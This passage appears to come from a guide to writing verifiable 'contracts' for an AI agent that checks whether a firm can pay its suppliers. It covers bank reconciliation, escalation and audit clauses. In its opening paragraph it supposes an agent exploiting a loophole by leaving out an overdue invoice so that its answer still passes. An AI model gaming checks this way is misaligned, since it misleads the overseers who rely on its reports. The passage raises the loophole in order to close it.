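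The supplier contract has a similar gap. R1 and R2 cover invoices due today, so if an invoice due on Thursday were still unpaid, an agent could leave it out and pass. The manager can fix the wording once somebody notices the gap, but no list of clauses will cover every case. The contract therefore also has to name who decides the cases it doesn't cover. Here that is the manager, which is another reason to record acceptance separately from success.

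### When the bank's record is wrong

The hardest error to detect is one in the primary source itself. Suppose that early on Friday the bank credits the firm with €50,000 meant for another company. The firm really has €412,000, but the bank service shows €462,000. The agent calculates:

€462,000 − €405,000 = €57,000

This is above the €20,000 reserve, so the agent answers "yes, with €37,000 to spare". The correct answer is still "no, €13,000 short", because if the firm pays its suppliers and the bank then takes back the €50,000, only €7,000 will remain in the account.

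Every clause passes. The balance came from the bank service with a genuine provenance tag and is less than a minute old. The agent read it twice and got the same figure. A model judge would find the same balance in the bank's response, and the manager or treasurer would see it on the bank's website. Hidden checks wouldn't help either, because the agent has done nothing wrong.

To detect the error, the firm needs a record that doesn't come from the bank. Its own ledger might show Thursday's balance of €455,000 and the overnight payment of €43,000, which leaves €412,000. R12 bars the ledger as a substitute because staff may not have entered every payment, but a mismatch between the two records can still trigger a warning. Accountants regularly make this comparison, which is called bank reconciliation.

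The two balances will often differ slightly, so asking about every difference would cause needless interruptions. The software can repeat R1's comparison using the ledger and escalate only if the answer changes. Suppose the bank correctly shows €412,000 but the ledger shows €415,000 because it is missing a €3,000 payment. Both balances give "no", so the manager can get the answer without anyone intervening.

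This check will miss the €50,000 error if the ledger automatically copies the bank's transactions, because both records will contain it, just as a judge and an agent can share a mistake. The ledger could also contain a separate error that happens to support the wrong answer. Naming the bank as the primary source determines which record the agent must use, but doesn't ensure that the record is correct.

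The contract can add four clauses:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R14. Overdue invoices (new) | In R1, R2 and the checks that support them, "due today" includes unpaid supplier invoices that were due earlier |
| R15. Objections (new) | The agent may report that it can't meet a clause or that two clauses conflict. The software records the run as escalated, and the manager decides what to do |
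| R16. Second record (new) | Before accepting an answer, the software repeats R1's comparison with a ledger balance that doesn't come from the bank. If one balance gives "yes" and the other "no", it escalates the run to the head of finance |
| R17. Audit (new) | Each year, a colleague reviews separate samples of accepted and rejected answers, using evidence that the original checks did not use |

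Under R16, the software would hold back Friday's "yes" and send both balances to the head of finance, who could ask the bank where the extra €50,000 came from.
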